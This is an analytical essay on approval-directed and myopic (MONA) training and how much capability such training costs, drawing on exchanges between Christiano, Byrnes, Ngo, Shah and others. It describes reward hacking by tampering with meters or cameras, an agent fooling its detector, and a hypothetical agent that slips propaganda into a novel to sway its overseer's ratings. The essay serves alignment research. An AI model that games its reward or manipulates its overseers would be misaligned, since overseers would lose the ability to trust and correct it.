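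Dai realized that he and Christiano had been discussing different overseers. He had assumed the one in Christiano's essay for Arbital, who gives a high rating only if she can anticipate the good consequences herself. Christiano agreed that he had been moving between two claims. That overseer makes the agent uncompetitive, because a model trained on historical data may predict good consequences that she cannot, and it will have no incentive to use those predictions to help her. Letting her reward what appears to work is the obvious remedy, but it makes the agent unsafe.

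He also conceded that an overseer sometimes expects good consequences simply because similar actions have had them before, and he thought this kind of reasoning too important to leave out. She loses competitiveness if she avoids it, but if she uses it, the same risks can appear even in an approval-directed agent whose overseer never waits to see the results of the action she is rating. This weakens the case for foresight-limited approval as well.

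Dai pointed out that people run this risk without any AI. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try many defences, find one that happens to fool the detector, and use it more from then on. This is a good reply to the claim that people understand why their own decisions work. Much of medicine and engineering relied on past results long before anyone had a theory to explain them. The reply is weaker for AI, because an agent selected for high ratings can find far more ways to fool the detector than a person trying things by hand. Relying on past results may be tolerable when few people have searched for ways to distort the record, but much less so after an intensive search.

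The exchange also shows why "approve only what you understand" is hard to apply as a rule. Christiano noted that any real action has many consequences the overseer understands and many she doesn't. She therefore can't sort actions into understood and not understood, and can only decide how much unexplained evidence to accept.

### Predicting an ideal verdict

Idealized approval avoids having to inform the actual overseer. The agent predicts what she would say if she knew enough and had thought for long enough, and acts on the prediction. Christiano gives a bare version in *Abstract approval-direction*, where the agent picks the action $a$ that maximizes

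$$V(a)=\text{how good the operator would consider } a \text{ to be, upon reflection.}$$

He compares it with an agent that maximizes a utility function $U$ over outcomes. To write down $U$, designers must first settle difficult questions, such as how to treat infinities and tiny probabilities, or which theory of rational decision to adopt. With $V$, they can leave these questions open. If the best current theory has a repugnant consequence that people can recognize, $V$ will give a low score to acting on it.

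The proposal belongs to a family that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means saying what is good by describing how to find out. Christiano thought all the most credible proposals for a powerful agent's goals belonged to this family, but he also thought that judging outcomes this way asks too much of the judge. She would have to evaluate whole futures spanning billions of years, in worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. But to judge an action, he argues, she needs to know everything the agent knows "and nothing more".

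His example is an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the agent's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A. If the agent's idealized overseer would eventually discover where the diamond is, she would rate the correct box 1 and the other 0, so the agent expects ratings of 0.7 for box A and 0.3 for box B. If she would know only what the agent knows, she would rate the boxes 0.7 and 0.3 herself. The agent picks box A in both cases. But if she had less evidence than the agent and thought box B 60% likely, an agent that knew this would pick box B even though its own evidence favours box A.

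The general rule behind the example is a standard fact about probability. Let $G(a)$ be how good the action really is by her standards, $K_{\text{agent}}$ what the agent knows, and $K_{\text{ideal}}$ what the idealized overseer would know. If $K_{\text{ideal}}$ includes all of $K_{\text{agent}}$, and both draw the right conclusions from the same starting probabilities, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[G(a)\mid K_{\text{ideal}}]\;\big|\;K_{\text{agent}}\big]=\mathbb{E}[G(a)\mid K_{\text{agent}}].$$

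The left side is the rating the agent expects from the overseer, and the right side is the agent's own forecast of how good the action is. Her extra knowledge doesn't change the expected rating, because the agent can only average over what she might discover. So if she would know at least as much as the agent, the agent's own forecast determines which action it chooses, and she contributes the standard of goodness in $G$.

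This makes idealized approval very powerful if it works. An agent guided by it would choose plan B without anyone having to explain pumping schedules. But the agent has to predict the approval of the right person under the right conditions. Christiano acknowledges that "the operator" and "upon reflection" are hard to define, and that goal-directed designs share this problem. In one version, he tried to give approval upon reflection a precise mathematical definition, for an AI that can only assign probabilities to statements about what algorithms output. He said he was pretty hesitant about the definitions.

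He also worried that thinking about a question for a very long time might change the person's priorities. She might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that she was living in a simulation, which an overseer in a thought experiment would have some grounds to suspect. An agent that predicted her perfectly would then act on the judgement of someone whose concerns the actual overseer does not share. In the notation above, $G$ would have changed while she was learning.

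Christiano considered the problem severe for his mathematical version, which relies on a "truly outlandish process of reflection", and much milder for ordinary approval-direction. A few hours of thought under normal conditions are unlikely to change the overseer's values or beliefs much. But they are also unlikely to teach her everything that a far more capable agent knows, and if the subject is unfamiliar enough, any reflection short enough to preserve her values will be too short to inform her.

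Christiano gets around this by giving the overseer helpers. The Arbital essay proposes starting with simple agents and simple overseers and scaling both up together. This requires only that each overseer approves of moving to a more powerful one and can recognize a real improvement. People can then carry out the reflection instead of imagining it, and use the verdicts as training data. *Abstract approval-direction* calls this a large practical advantage because it turns a speculative proposal into something engineers could build. The reflection also shrinks to perhaps a week of work between a person and existing AI systems. Christiano calls it a big open question whether that would inform the person well enough to judge the agent's decisions.

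### What assisted oversight has achieved so far

Researchers have begun to measure how much assistance helps, mostly on questions with known answers. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, aimed to combine people and AI so that human oversight can keep up as models improve. Their full paper, from October 2025, tested this on checking the factual claims in AI output. Relying on the AI's rating when it was confident and on people otherwise gave better results than using either alone. An AI assistant made the people more accurate still, but they relied on it too much when it showed them its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

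That result favours strengthening the overseer's own judgement over presenting her with the agent's conclusions. But this safer kind of help may not exist for long-range consequences. A fact-checker can read a source to see whether it supports a claim, whereas the evidence for a forecast about year 15 may be a statistical model that the overseer can't assess any better than the forecast itself.

Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), asked how oversight fares as the gap in ability grows. They treated it as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system and gave both Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. They also modelled a chain, as in amplification, in which each trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. For a total gap of 400 points, at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score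 about ten points out of eleven, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in computer code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The chances fell further against stronger systems. These are extrapolations from games, and the difference between debate and the other games suggests that the results depend heavily on the task. Still, they make it hard to assume that a chain of helpers will work just because each step is small. None of the games tests whether an overseer can judge the effects of a real decision years in advance.

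A theoretical result from the same year bears more directly on the difficulty with forecasts. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many plausible parts that its opponent knows there is an error somewhere but can't find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), devised a protocol to counter this. A prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator assigns each a probability instead of having to locate the error. The prover then challenges an estimate, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. Brown-Cohen et al. prove that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent.

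The proof assumes stability, which means roughly that tiny changes in the probabilities of the parts must not change the answer to the main question. Many arguments meet this condition because independent pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. A long-range forecast often doesn't, because it depends on every step in a chain. Suppose plan B succeeds only if 20 yearly effects all occur in sequence, and assume the effects are independent. If the estimator puts each effect at 99%, the plan has about an 82% chance of success, but if the true figure for each is 96%, the chance is about 44%. An error of three percentage points, which no judge would notice in any single year, can therefore change whether the overseer should approve the plan.

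## How much capability is lost when the overseer's foresight is the limit

An overseer who can't tell whether a forecast for year 15 is sound can rely on her own foresight and not choose plan B. In the water example, the city then loses 5 of the 9 available points, but those numbers were invented, and people who have thought about how much capability would really be lost disagree greatly.

Byrnes, who also doubted that amplification would produce anything powerful, gives the most pessimistic estimate. He wrote *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* in 2023 about a scheme he had heard about from Holden Karnofsky, and added MONA to the title in 2025, after Shah confirmed that the two were the same idea. Byrnes imagines one company whose chief executive insists on step-by-step approval and another whose chief executive lets the team build the most powerful AI it can. The alignment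 tax is how much more powerful the second company's AI is. For AI advanced enough to transform the world, he thinks the tax could be "potentially infinite", meaning that the first company's AI could do nothing of significance.

### Picking the useful proposal

In Byrnes's scheme, the AI thinks inside a sealed environment, perhaps for hours, and then proposes one step in the outside world, such as sending an email. Occasionally an auditor halts the process and judges the proposal without carrying it out. Training then adjusts only what the AI did since its previous step. The proposal has to look good to the auditor, but nobody has to understand how the AI arrived at it.

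Byrnes compares an approval-based agent to an employee who believes, whenever she writes an email, that the world will end the moment before she presses Send. Her boss will then meet her at the gates of heaven and judge whether sending it would have been right for the project. When the world doesn't end, she shrugs and believes the same about the next email. The effects of an email matter to her only if her boss would have anticipated them. Byrnes thinks it is misleading to picture an employee who just doesn't care about the company, because even a lazy employee knows that she will see her boss next week and that people may answer her emails.

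An ordinary manager's staff throw out most of the useless ideas before she sees them. The auditor gets no such help, because training gives the AI no reason to prefer a useful proposal to a useless one with the same score. Byrnes concludes that the auditor must be able to pick out the only proposal that would advance the project from among 1,000 or 1,000,000 that look similar, which is harder than confirming that a good proposal is good.

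Some arithmetic shows how much harder this is. Suppose one of $N$ proposals is useful and the auditor always gives it the top rating, but she also gives each useless one the top rating with probability $\varepsilon$. If the AI chooses at random among the top-rated proposals, the chance that it chooses the useful one is

$$\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N}{N\varepsilon}.$$

| Proposals that look alike | Auditor wrong about 1 in 100 | Auditor wrong about 1 in 10,000 |
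|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

An auditor who approves only one in a hundred useless proposals would seem excellent if tested on single proposals. But if she had to judge a thousand proposals, she would usually send the project in a useless direction.

How much this matters depends on where the proposals come from. A language model has learned from human writing, so its first idea is often roughly what a competent person would suggest, and it may never come up with most of the million alternatives. Byrnes's argument assumes an AI that learns mainly by reinforcement, much as a brain learns during a lifetime, and he warns that the argument might not apply to language models. But the longer a model trains against an auditor's ratings, the less anyone can rely on its original habits to limit what it proposes.

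### Judging work from outside

In Byrnes's first example, an AI designing an aircraft proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what tempering temperature the factory uses for its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but to know that, the auditor would have to understand the design so far, along with a good deal of aerospace engineering and metallurgy. The AI has built up its sense of the project over many steps, while the auditor is new to it. Byrnes expects such a project to go worse than if the auditor had run it herself, unless each audit repeats a large part of the work.

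The usual reply is that judging a plan is easier than making one. Lindner told Filan that he often reads a student's research proposal and sees at once that someone should do it, though he would never have thought of it himself. He expects that an agent trained on his judgements could become much better at research than he is, and that better researchers could train a still better agent. Farquhar and colleagues rely on the same difference when they suggest that an overseer rate a step by how useful it would be if the agent carried on. She would be too strict if she asked whether she could finish the job herself after that step. Their method lets her approve the start of a plan she couldn't execute.

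This is a strong reply for research proposals, which people write to persuade readers who weren't involved, but the bolt email is a single line with no argument for approving it. A commenter on the announcement of MONA by Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the advantage of judging ideas over producing them varies by task. Where good ideas are harder to judge than to produce, the overseer in effect works without the agent's help.

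MONA allows the agent to argue for a proposal by explaining it. Byrnes thinks training would reward clear explanations. He also expects them to become more elaborate over time, gradually turning into manipulation and, where the auditor can't check them, disinformation. He considers this far less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape. But it makes explanations less useful, because an auditor who has to discount every claim she can't check can rely only on her own knowledge.

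Shah's overseer can at least read the record of everything the agent has done so far. A commenter who had worked out a similar scheme for models that reason at length thought this would become hopeless for very long records, and wanted AI debaters to search them for her. A debater might point out that an impressive step only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier (a token is a word or part of one). The commenter would also have her mark down any leap she couldn't follow, even a correct one, and prefer many small steps to the same conclusion. An agent trained this way would be slower, but it could still reach conclusions that she can follow in small steps.

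Careful ratings also cost money, and Lindner thought producing them would probably cost more than MONA saves by simplifying the training computation. But he had seen MONA agents learn more efficiently in some experiments, because a good first step earned its reward immediately and the agent then explored from there.

### Finding things out

Byrnes thinks the agent would be especially bad at gathering information. In his second example, an AI working on laser sensors for cars reports that it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes to buy the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can check whether she would be unsure herself, but not whether the AI is, and the AI may already know the answer from other things it has read. Training rewards whichever text scores best in the audit, whether or not it is true. Byrnes assumes that nobody can read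 the AI's uncertainty directly from its internal workings. If someone could, training could reward honest reports.

For a $225 document the harm is small, and a sensible auditor would approve every such request. But suppose an answer costs 10 units to obtain and a wrong guess costs 100. If $p$ is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, finding out pays only when

$$100p>10.$$

On average, finding out gains 30 units at $p=0.4$ but loses 9 at $p=0.01$. The request may read the same in both cases, so the auditor has to accept both or refuse both. Decisions like this may make up most of the work in a project that depends on wind-tunnel tests, clinical trials or years of pressure readings.

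Within a single step, though, the problem largely disappears. Byrnes notes that an AI that knows what it is confused about can think harder about it and make a better proposal, which then scores better in the audit. If the laser standard were already in the AI's sealed library, the AI would learn during training to look there whenever doing so improved its proposals. The handicap applies to information the AI must get from outside the step, so designers can reduce it by making more information available within each step.

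### Making the steps larger

When a commenter asked how MONA would train an agent to use a computer, Shah recommended larger steps. If each action is as small as clicking a button, he said, the designers should let the agent take perhaps 100 actions before anyone rates them. Lindner gave Filan a similar example about research. Ordinary training might let the agent work for a day and score the final result, while MONA might let it work for an hour and ask whether its approach is good.

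When the agent takes small steps, Shah would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. Suppose the agent is booking a restaurant table, and the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu". When the menu appears, she sees the mistake and approves going back. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still able to do useful work, and he took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

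It is easy to see why he wasn't worried about occasional mistakes. If a booking takes 100 correct clicks, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and each wrong click takes a correct one to undo, the job needs on average about

$$\frac{100}{0.95-0.05}\approx 111$$

clicks. If a single wrong click ruined everything, the agent would finish only $0.95^{100}$ of its jobs, or about 0.6%. Bad approvals are therefore cheap where the overseer sees the damage at once and can reverse it. A bad pumping schedule may take years to show itself, and nobody can click "back" on a worn-out pipe.

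Farquhar and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the agent looks ahead a fixed number of steps, $M$, and the overseer's approval takes over from there:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j)+r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})\right].$$

As a rule of thumb, a larger $M$ makes the agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step reward hacking. Making each step longer has much the same effect.

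In the water meter example, MONA kept the water clean because the overseer rated the recalibration before the cheap treatment could earn anything. If servicing the meters and choosing the treatment become one step, recalibration plus cheap treatment scores 12, while honest servicing plus standard treatment scores 6, including the overseer's one point of approval. The agent would spoil the water again unless the overseer recognized the problem with this combination and rated it below −6. Designers can therefore recover capability by using longer steps only as far as she can judge what happens within them.

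### Move 37

The last part of Byrnes's argument concerns good actions that people can't understand. The standard example is the 37th move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The move looked like a blunder and baffled top players, who recognized it as brilliant after the game. Byrnes quotes expert commentators who said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for moves like AlphaGo's.

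Ordinary reinforcement learning can find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 because such moves win games. Under MONA, training discourages the move if the overseer thinks it is a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues concede that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with their method, because the foresight behind it surprised humans.

They add that the move was safe to reward only because Go, like chess, defines winning exactly. Elsewhere, an incomprehensible strategy that scores well may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the measurement, and people can't reliably tell which. In the water example, an overseer who rejects whatever she can't follow loses plan B, but she would also reject plan C if its scheme were equally obscure. How much capability she loses therefore depends on how many incomprehensible plans are good, and nobody knows that for the kinds of work people hope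 to hand over to AI.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that Move 37 was as incomprehensible as its reputation suggests. When Lee returned to the table and saw AlphaGo's move, he didn't laugh, and he thought about it for a long time. The commentators were still sceptical but seemed to half understand it. A strong amateur would have rated the move poorly, but Filan thinks one of the best players of the day might have rated it well. He also points to new opening moves that Go programs discovered. Some look wrong until one plays out the next ten moves or so, in a game that typically lasts about 200. An overseer who could look about ten moves ahead might approve many of them.

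Lindner thought a team of experts debating the move might also have come to accept it. He accepts that this kind of training would still miss some exceptional moves, but expects that it could produce a significantly superhuman Go player. For AI in general, he claims that MONA could be good enough for work such as automating alignment research, not that it would match what outcome training might achieve with a good reward and some luck.

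An agent can also surpass people without doing anything they would find strange, for example through speed and scale, which Farquhar and colleagues mention. An agent could reread all of a water company's maintenance records each night and compare them with that day's pressure readings. No company could have its engineers do this, but an overseer could easily approve each comparison. If most of the benefit of advanced AI comes from doing ordinary things at very large scale, the loss of capability may be modest. Byrnes's view is more plausible for inventing new technology, where he thinks success comes from figuring things out in ways that are hard to explain to an outsider.

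### What DeepSeek's training shows

For reasoning problems with checkable answers, at least one leading developer has found that it can do without step ratings. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward, $r_i$, with the rest:

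$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}.$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes everything in the correct answers more likely, including false starts that the model later corrected. R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also learned to check and reconsider its work, though DeepSeek had not taught it to. The developers had suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model could discover. Byrnes has the same worry about Move 37, and here it applies to school mathematics.

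DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to rate the reasoning because the model might learn to exploit the networks' mistakes, and retraining them would be expensive. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project as a case study in how research ideas develop, lists further reasons from the company's report. DeepSeek tried rating individual steps early on but stopped because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

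This is weaker evidence against approval than it first appears, because DeepSeek's objection also covered networks that rate only the final answer. The contrast was between checking an answer and judging it. For writing and general conversation, where a program can't check the answer, DeepSeek did use learned raters, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final round of R1's reinforcement learning, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also attributes DeepSeek's success without step ratings to the checkable tasks, and questions whether outcome rewards would be enough for something like creative writing. Running a water supply for decades is closer to creative writing in this respect, since no program can mark plan B correct on the day the agent proposes it.

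The lesson of DeepSeek's experience also depends on what counts as a step. A model's reasoning about a mathematics problem changes nothing in the outside world, so under the scheme Byrnes describes, the whole chain of reasoning would count as one step, however long it was, and the auditor would rate only the output. Lindner similarly says that training chatbots on human feedback is already a kind of MONA, because developers typically optimize one response at a time. DeepSeek's failed attempt is therefore much weaker evidence against rating finished proposals than against rating fragments of reasoning.

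Byrnes wrote in 2023 that the tax might be zero or even negative for the AI of the day, which wasn't very good at figuring things out or learning from its mistakes. R1-Zero weakens that reassurance, because a model that learns to find its own errors can lose more capability when its rater can't follow what it is doing.

### Agents that act over many turns

The choice between approval and outcomes matters most when an agent acts, sees what happens and acts again. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) passes credit for a good result between the turns that led to it, then divides that credit among the words within each turn, and reports gains on search and other agent tasks. MONA would rule out passing credit between turns. The reported gains come from both steps together, so they don't show how much capability an agent would lose if an overseer's approval replaced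 the credit from later turns.

Laboratories that rate individual steps may still credit a step for the ratings of later ones, because process supervision, as Lindner noted in 2025, usually optimizes the sum of the ratings. A commenter on MONA asked why companies hadn't already adopted it if it worked. Shah declined to speculate about them in public, though he thought no laboratory was close to finding every improvement available to it. His own paper had also advised against using MONA yet. Laboratories' choices are therefore weak evidence about what approval could achieve with the same effort.

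No published study appears to directly compare far-sighted step approval with outcome training on long, realistic tasks. Farquhar and colleagues wanted more realistic settings, but at the time they struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. They used two-step language-model tasks designed to make cheating easy to see. The core team has since moved on to other work.

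A small follow-up experiment illustrates how hard it is to measure the lost capability. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced perfect approval with approval from trained classifiers in the camera grid world. His best agent of this kind never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath attributes the failure to too little training. His agent had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million.

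Filan has suggested a cleaner test, in which a Go program learns from the judgement of an existing program about as strong as a good amateur, to see how far it surpasses that overseer. A comparison program trained on game results would have no flawed score to exploit, because Go defines winning exactly. If both had enough training, any remaining gap between them would measure only lost capability, and not cheating that the overseer had prevented.

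## Whether approving forecast consequences amounts to rewarding outcomes

In the Go experiment that Filan proposed, the weaker program would rate each move by estimating its chance of leading to a win. Its approval would be a forecast of the same result that ordinary training uses as the reward. Ngo had raised the general problem in a 2020 essay against myopic training. He argued that if the overseer has to forecast an action's results before she can rate it, she might as well skip the forecast and reward the results when they arrive.

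### Forecasting instead of waiting

A myopic agent gets no credit for later rewards, so the rating it receives for an action has to reflect everything about the future that the agent should take into account. To give such a rating, a competent overseer has to work out which outcomes the action leads to and how good they are. Ngo describes the overseer as calculating a reward in her head and converting it into a value function.

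Ngo thinks judging an action before seeing its results is much harder than judging the results. If the agent sends an email under myopic training, the overseer has to decide immediately whether it was a good one. Under ordinary training, she can give it a reward of 0, then reward the agent later if the reply shows that the email worked. The training algorithm then traces that reward back to the email, a process called credit assignment. She can likewise judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after someone has tried it. Ngo thinks AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to build if its designers had needed to understand the merits of each move before they could train the program to play it.

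He allows some exceptions. Plans that take decades require forecasts under either method. He would also view myopic training more favorably if passing credit back over long periods turned out to be a serious bottleneck. An overseer may also be able to judge some things immediately, such as whether the agent's reasoning is manipulative, though hindsight can help even there. If a plan changes sharply once the overseer starts paying attention, the original plan was probably manipulative.

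Ngo's more provocative claim is that the extra work does not improve safety. An agent that plans ahead to reach rewarding states does well under ordinary training, and the same kind of agent also does well under myopic training if the overseer's ratings reflect the same future rewards. Ngo supports this with a short algebraic argument.

### Turning approval into reward

Write $M(s,a)$ for the overseer's approval of action $a$ in state $s$. (In this section, $M$ no longer stands for a number of steps.) Let $Q^*(s,a)$, the optimal action-value function, be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. For any reward $r$, it satisfies

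$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that might come next. An agent trained on total reward should take the action with the highest $Q^*$.

Ngo points out that every approval function is the $Q^*$ of some reward. To find that reward, subtract from each approval the best approval available at the next step:

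$$r(s,a)=M(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}M(s',a')\Big].$$

At the last step there is nothing to subtract. To check the claim, put this reward into the equation for $Q^*$ and try $M$ as the solution:

$$M(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}M(s',a')\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}M(s',a')\Big]=M(s,a).$$

The two middle terms cancel, so $M$ solves the equation. If the task has a fixed last step, or if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the ratings are bounded, the solution is unique, so $Q^*=M$. The myopic agent takes the action with the highest $M$, and the far-sighted agent trained on $r$ takes the action with the highest $Q^*$. Apart from ties, they choose the same action in every state.

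For example, suppose an agent prepares a budget in two steps, with $\gamma=0.9$. It can begin by checking the figures, which the overseer rates 8, or by writing a cheerful summary, which she rates 6. Her mood affects her later ratings. After the dull business of checking, the best second step earns a 4, but after the cheerful summary it earns a 10. The equivalent rewards for the first step are

$$8-0.9\times4=4.4\qquad\text{and}\qquad 6-0.9\times10=-3.$$

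| First step | Approval | Best approval at second step | Equivalent reward | Best total of equivalent rewards | Best total of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the figures | 8 | 4 | 4.4 | 8 | 11.6 |
| Write a cheerful summary | 6 | 10 | −3 | 6 | 15 |

The equivalent rewards total $4.4+0.9\times4=8$ and $-3+0.9\times10=6$, which are the original approvals. Both agents check the figures.

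The conversion can be difficult in practice because it requires finding the highest approval for any action available in the next state, and there may be infinitely many actions. Ngo expects that designers could usually approximate it. Shah asked why they would want to, since the agent can already learn which action is best from approval, but would have to work it out again from a series of converted rewards. Ngo agreed that myopic training would do better if designers only converted approval into rewards. Rewards would have an advantage only if the overseer used later ones to correct her earlier misjudgements. But then the two methods would no longer recommend the same actions, and the algebra behind the conversion would not apply.

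### Why adding up approvals is different

The last column of the table shows what happens if designers use the approvals as ordinary rewards and train the agent on their total. The cheerful summary now scores higher, 15 to 11.6, because it makes the overseer more generous at the second step. The subtraction had deducted that effect from the summary's score.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show how badly this can go in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Their example has an ordinary state with zero reward, a halfway state with a reward of −1, and a goal state that gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the ordinary state. Attempts to leave the ordinary state usually fail. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and one attempt in 100 succeeds. A round trip then takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

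Suppose the designers assign the halfway state a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal. Staying there forever then earns 1 per step, while the round trip earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. So the agent stays in the halfway state, where it actually loses 1 per step, the worst possible result.

Designers can make this mistake without noticing. People often choose between two steps by where the steps lead, but a common method of learning rewards assumes that they choose by each step's immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons between single steps, the method recovers the value function (up to a constant) and treats it as the reward. If designers then train an agent to maximize the long-run total of this learned reward, the agent may pursue only the means to a goal and not the goal itself.

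Ngo's subtraction prevents this because it deducts the high approval still available in the state the agent has reached. Myopic optimization also prevents it, because it never adds up the approvals. So although the algebra shows that approval is equivalent to some reward, designers cannot use an overseer's far-sighted ratings as that reward without the subtraction.

### Which reward the approval stands for

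The equivalence holds for every approval function, even absurd ones. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who took part in the discussion, suggested an overseer who rates each action with a random number between 0 and 1. Her ratings are also optimal action values for some reward. If that were enough to make an agent dangerous, an agent that behaved randomly would also gather resources and resist shutdown. Turner concluded that any argument about approval must depend on how the overseer arrives at her ratings.

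He also noted that the equivalent reward need not be a reward for outcomes. Suppose an agent can make the same sale by telling a customer the truth or by lying to her, and the overseer rates the truth 1 and the lie 0. A reward that depends only on the sale would be the same for both actions, so it can't reproduce the overseer's ratings. The equivalent reward has to depend on the action itself. This refutes the claim that all approval is really a reward for outcomes.

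Whether it helps an actual overseer depends on how she judges actions. Shah thought that people mostly use habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when something is new to them. Most people reject killing one patient to provide organs for five others, for example, and he doubted that they do so by forecasting the results. Ngo thought that people naturally think in terms of outcomes, and the two broadly agreed that this was their main disagreement. But Shah accepted that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than herself would probably have to rely on estimates of consequences. If she rates actions only by their consequences, she must rate the truth and the lie the same, and her approval no longer differs from outcome reward in this respect.

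The stronger form of the equivalence runs the other way. Start with a reward $R$ that designers have already chosen, and let the overseer's approval equal its optimal action-value function. The conversion formula then returns the original reward:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]=R(s,a).$$

An agent that maximizes this approval one step at a time behaves exactly like an agent that maximizes the long-run total of $R$. Farquhar and colleagues prove the same result for MONA in their theorem about ideal approval.

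In this case, approving forecast consequences amounts to optimizing outcomes in the selection sense, because both agents choose the actions with the best forecast results. The algebra doesn't apply to the other two senses. The approval-trained agent may never have received feedback based on an actual result, and two agents that always choose the same actions could still have different motives. Turner realized midway through the exchange that he had been discussing how an agent thinks, while Ngo had been discussing how people train it.

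### When the forecasts are wrong

Exact equality with a given reward requires perfect forecasts of that reward, or at least forecasts that always put the best action first. If the overseer's ratings are only close, the result is also close. Suppose every rating is within $\delta$ of the true $Q^*$. If the agent takes action $a$ when the best action was $a^*$, then

$$Q^*(s,a)\ge M(s,a)-\delta\ge M(s,a^*)-\delta\ge Q^*(s,a^*)-2\delta.$$

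The agent therefore loses at most $2\delta$ of reward per decision. If errors are at most half a point, an agent that makes 20 decisions loses at most 20 points of reward compared with an agent that optimizes the outcome perfectly.

This is reassuring if the reward is sound. If the reward is flawed, the overseer's errors may protect her, as they did when she failed to foresee that recalibrating the water meters would produce a high score.

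The two methods therefore fail differently. A foresight-limited agent follows the overseer's mistakes, overusing plans she overrates and neglecting plans she underrates. An agent trained on outcomes exploits mistakes in the reward, including ones nobody has noticed, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. The case for limited foresight relied on Shah's argument that small errors like the overseer's seldom add up to a catastrophe.

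Ngo limits the equivalence to training that the agent can't influence. Suppose a fault lets the agent set its own reward to 100 for one step, but only in a room three steps away. With $\gamma=0.9$, the fault is worth about 73 to an agent trained on total reward, so it will give up a lot of other reward to reach the room. A myopic agent gains nothing by walking towards the room, although it may use the fault if it is already inside.

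He didn't think this mattered much. He argued that, with basic precautions, an agent would be very unlikely to stumble on a way to alter its own training code. If it did alter the code, he thought, it must already have intended to, and the important task was to keep such intentions from arising. That may be true of training code, but a reward can also depend on cameras, meters and records, which an agent can affect in its ordinary work. In the camera grid world of Farquhar and colleagues, the agent's task is to push a block, and it can tamper with its reward just by doing that.

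### Forecasting the value and forecasting the verdict

An agent can also influence its overseer during training. Ngo thinks this is as much a problem for myopic training as for ordinary training, at least if the myopic agent is to be competitive. He imagines an agent that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, because its designers assume it can't manipulate anyone in a single paragraph. The agent plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. To rate the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, including what the propaganda will say. The predicted propaganda persuades her a little, so she rates the opening slightly higher. Training then reinforces the kind of planning that produced the paragraph.

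If the overseer predicts only that there will be propaganda, without imagining it in detail, Ngo argues that she can't tell whether it will help sell the book. And if her forecasts are too vague to reproduce the propaganda, they are probably too vague for other work. For example, an overseer supervising the building of a rocket has to know months in advance which nuts and bolts it will need, or she can't approve of the agent making them.

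The rocket comparison is less convincing than the rest of the argument. An engineer can approve a bolt because it meets a specification, without imagining the launch. But propaganda works through its wording, which a person would have to reproduce closely to be affected by it. Ngo replies that engineering generally depends more on exact details than persuasion does. Neither he nor his critics offered evidence on this point.

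Evan Hubinger, another participant, pointed out that imitation-based amplification is an exception, because the overseer never rates the agent's actions. She decides what she would do herself, and training rewards the agent for matching it, so the agent can't use propaganda in its output to raise its rating. Ngo accepted this, but doubted that agents trained by imitation would be competitive.

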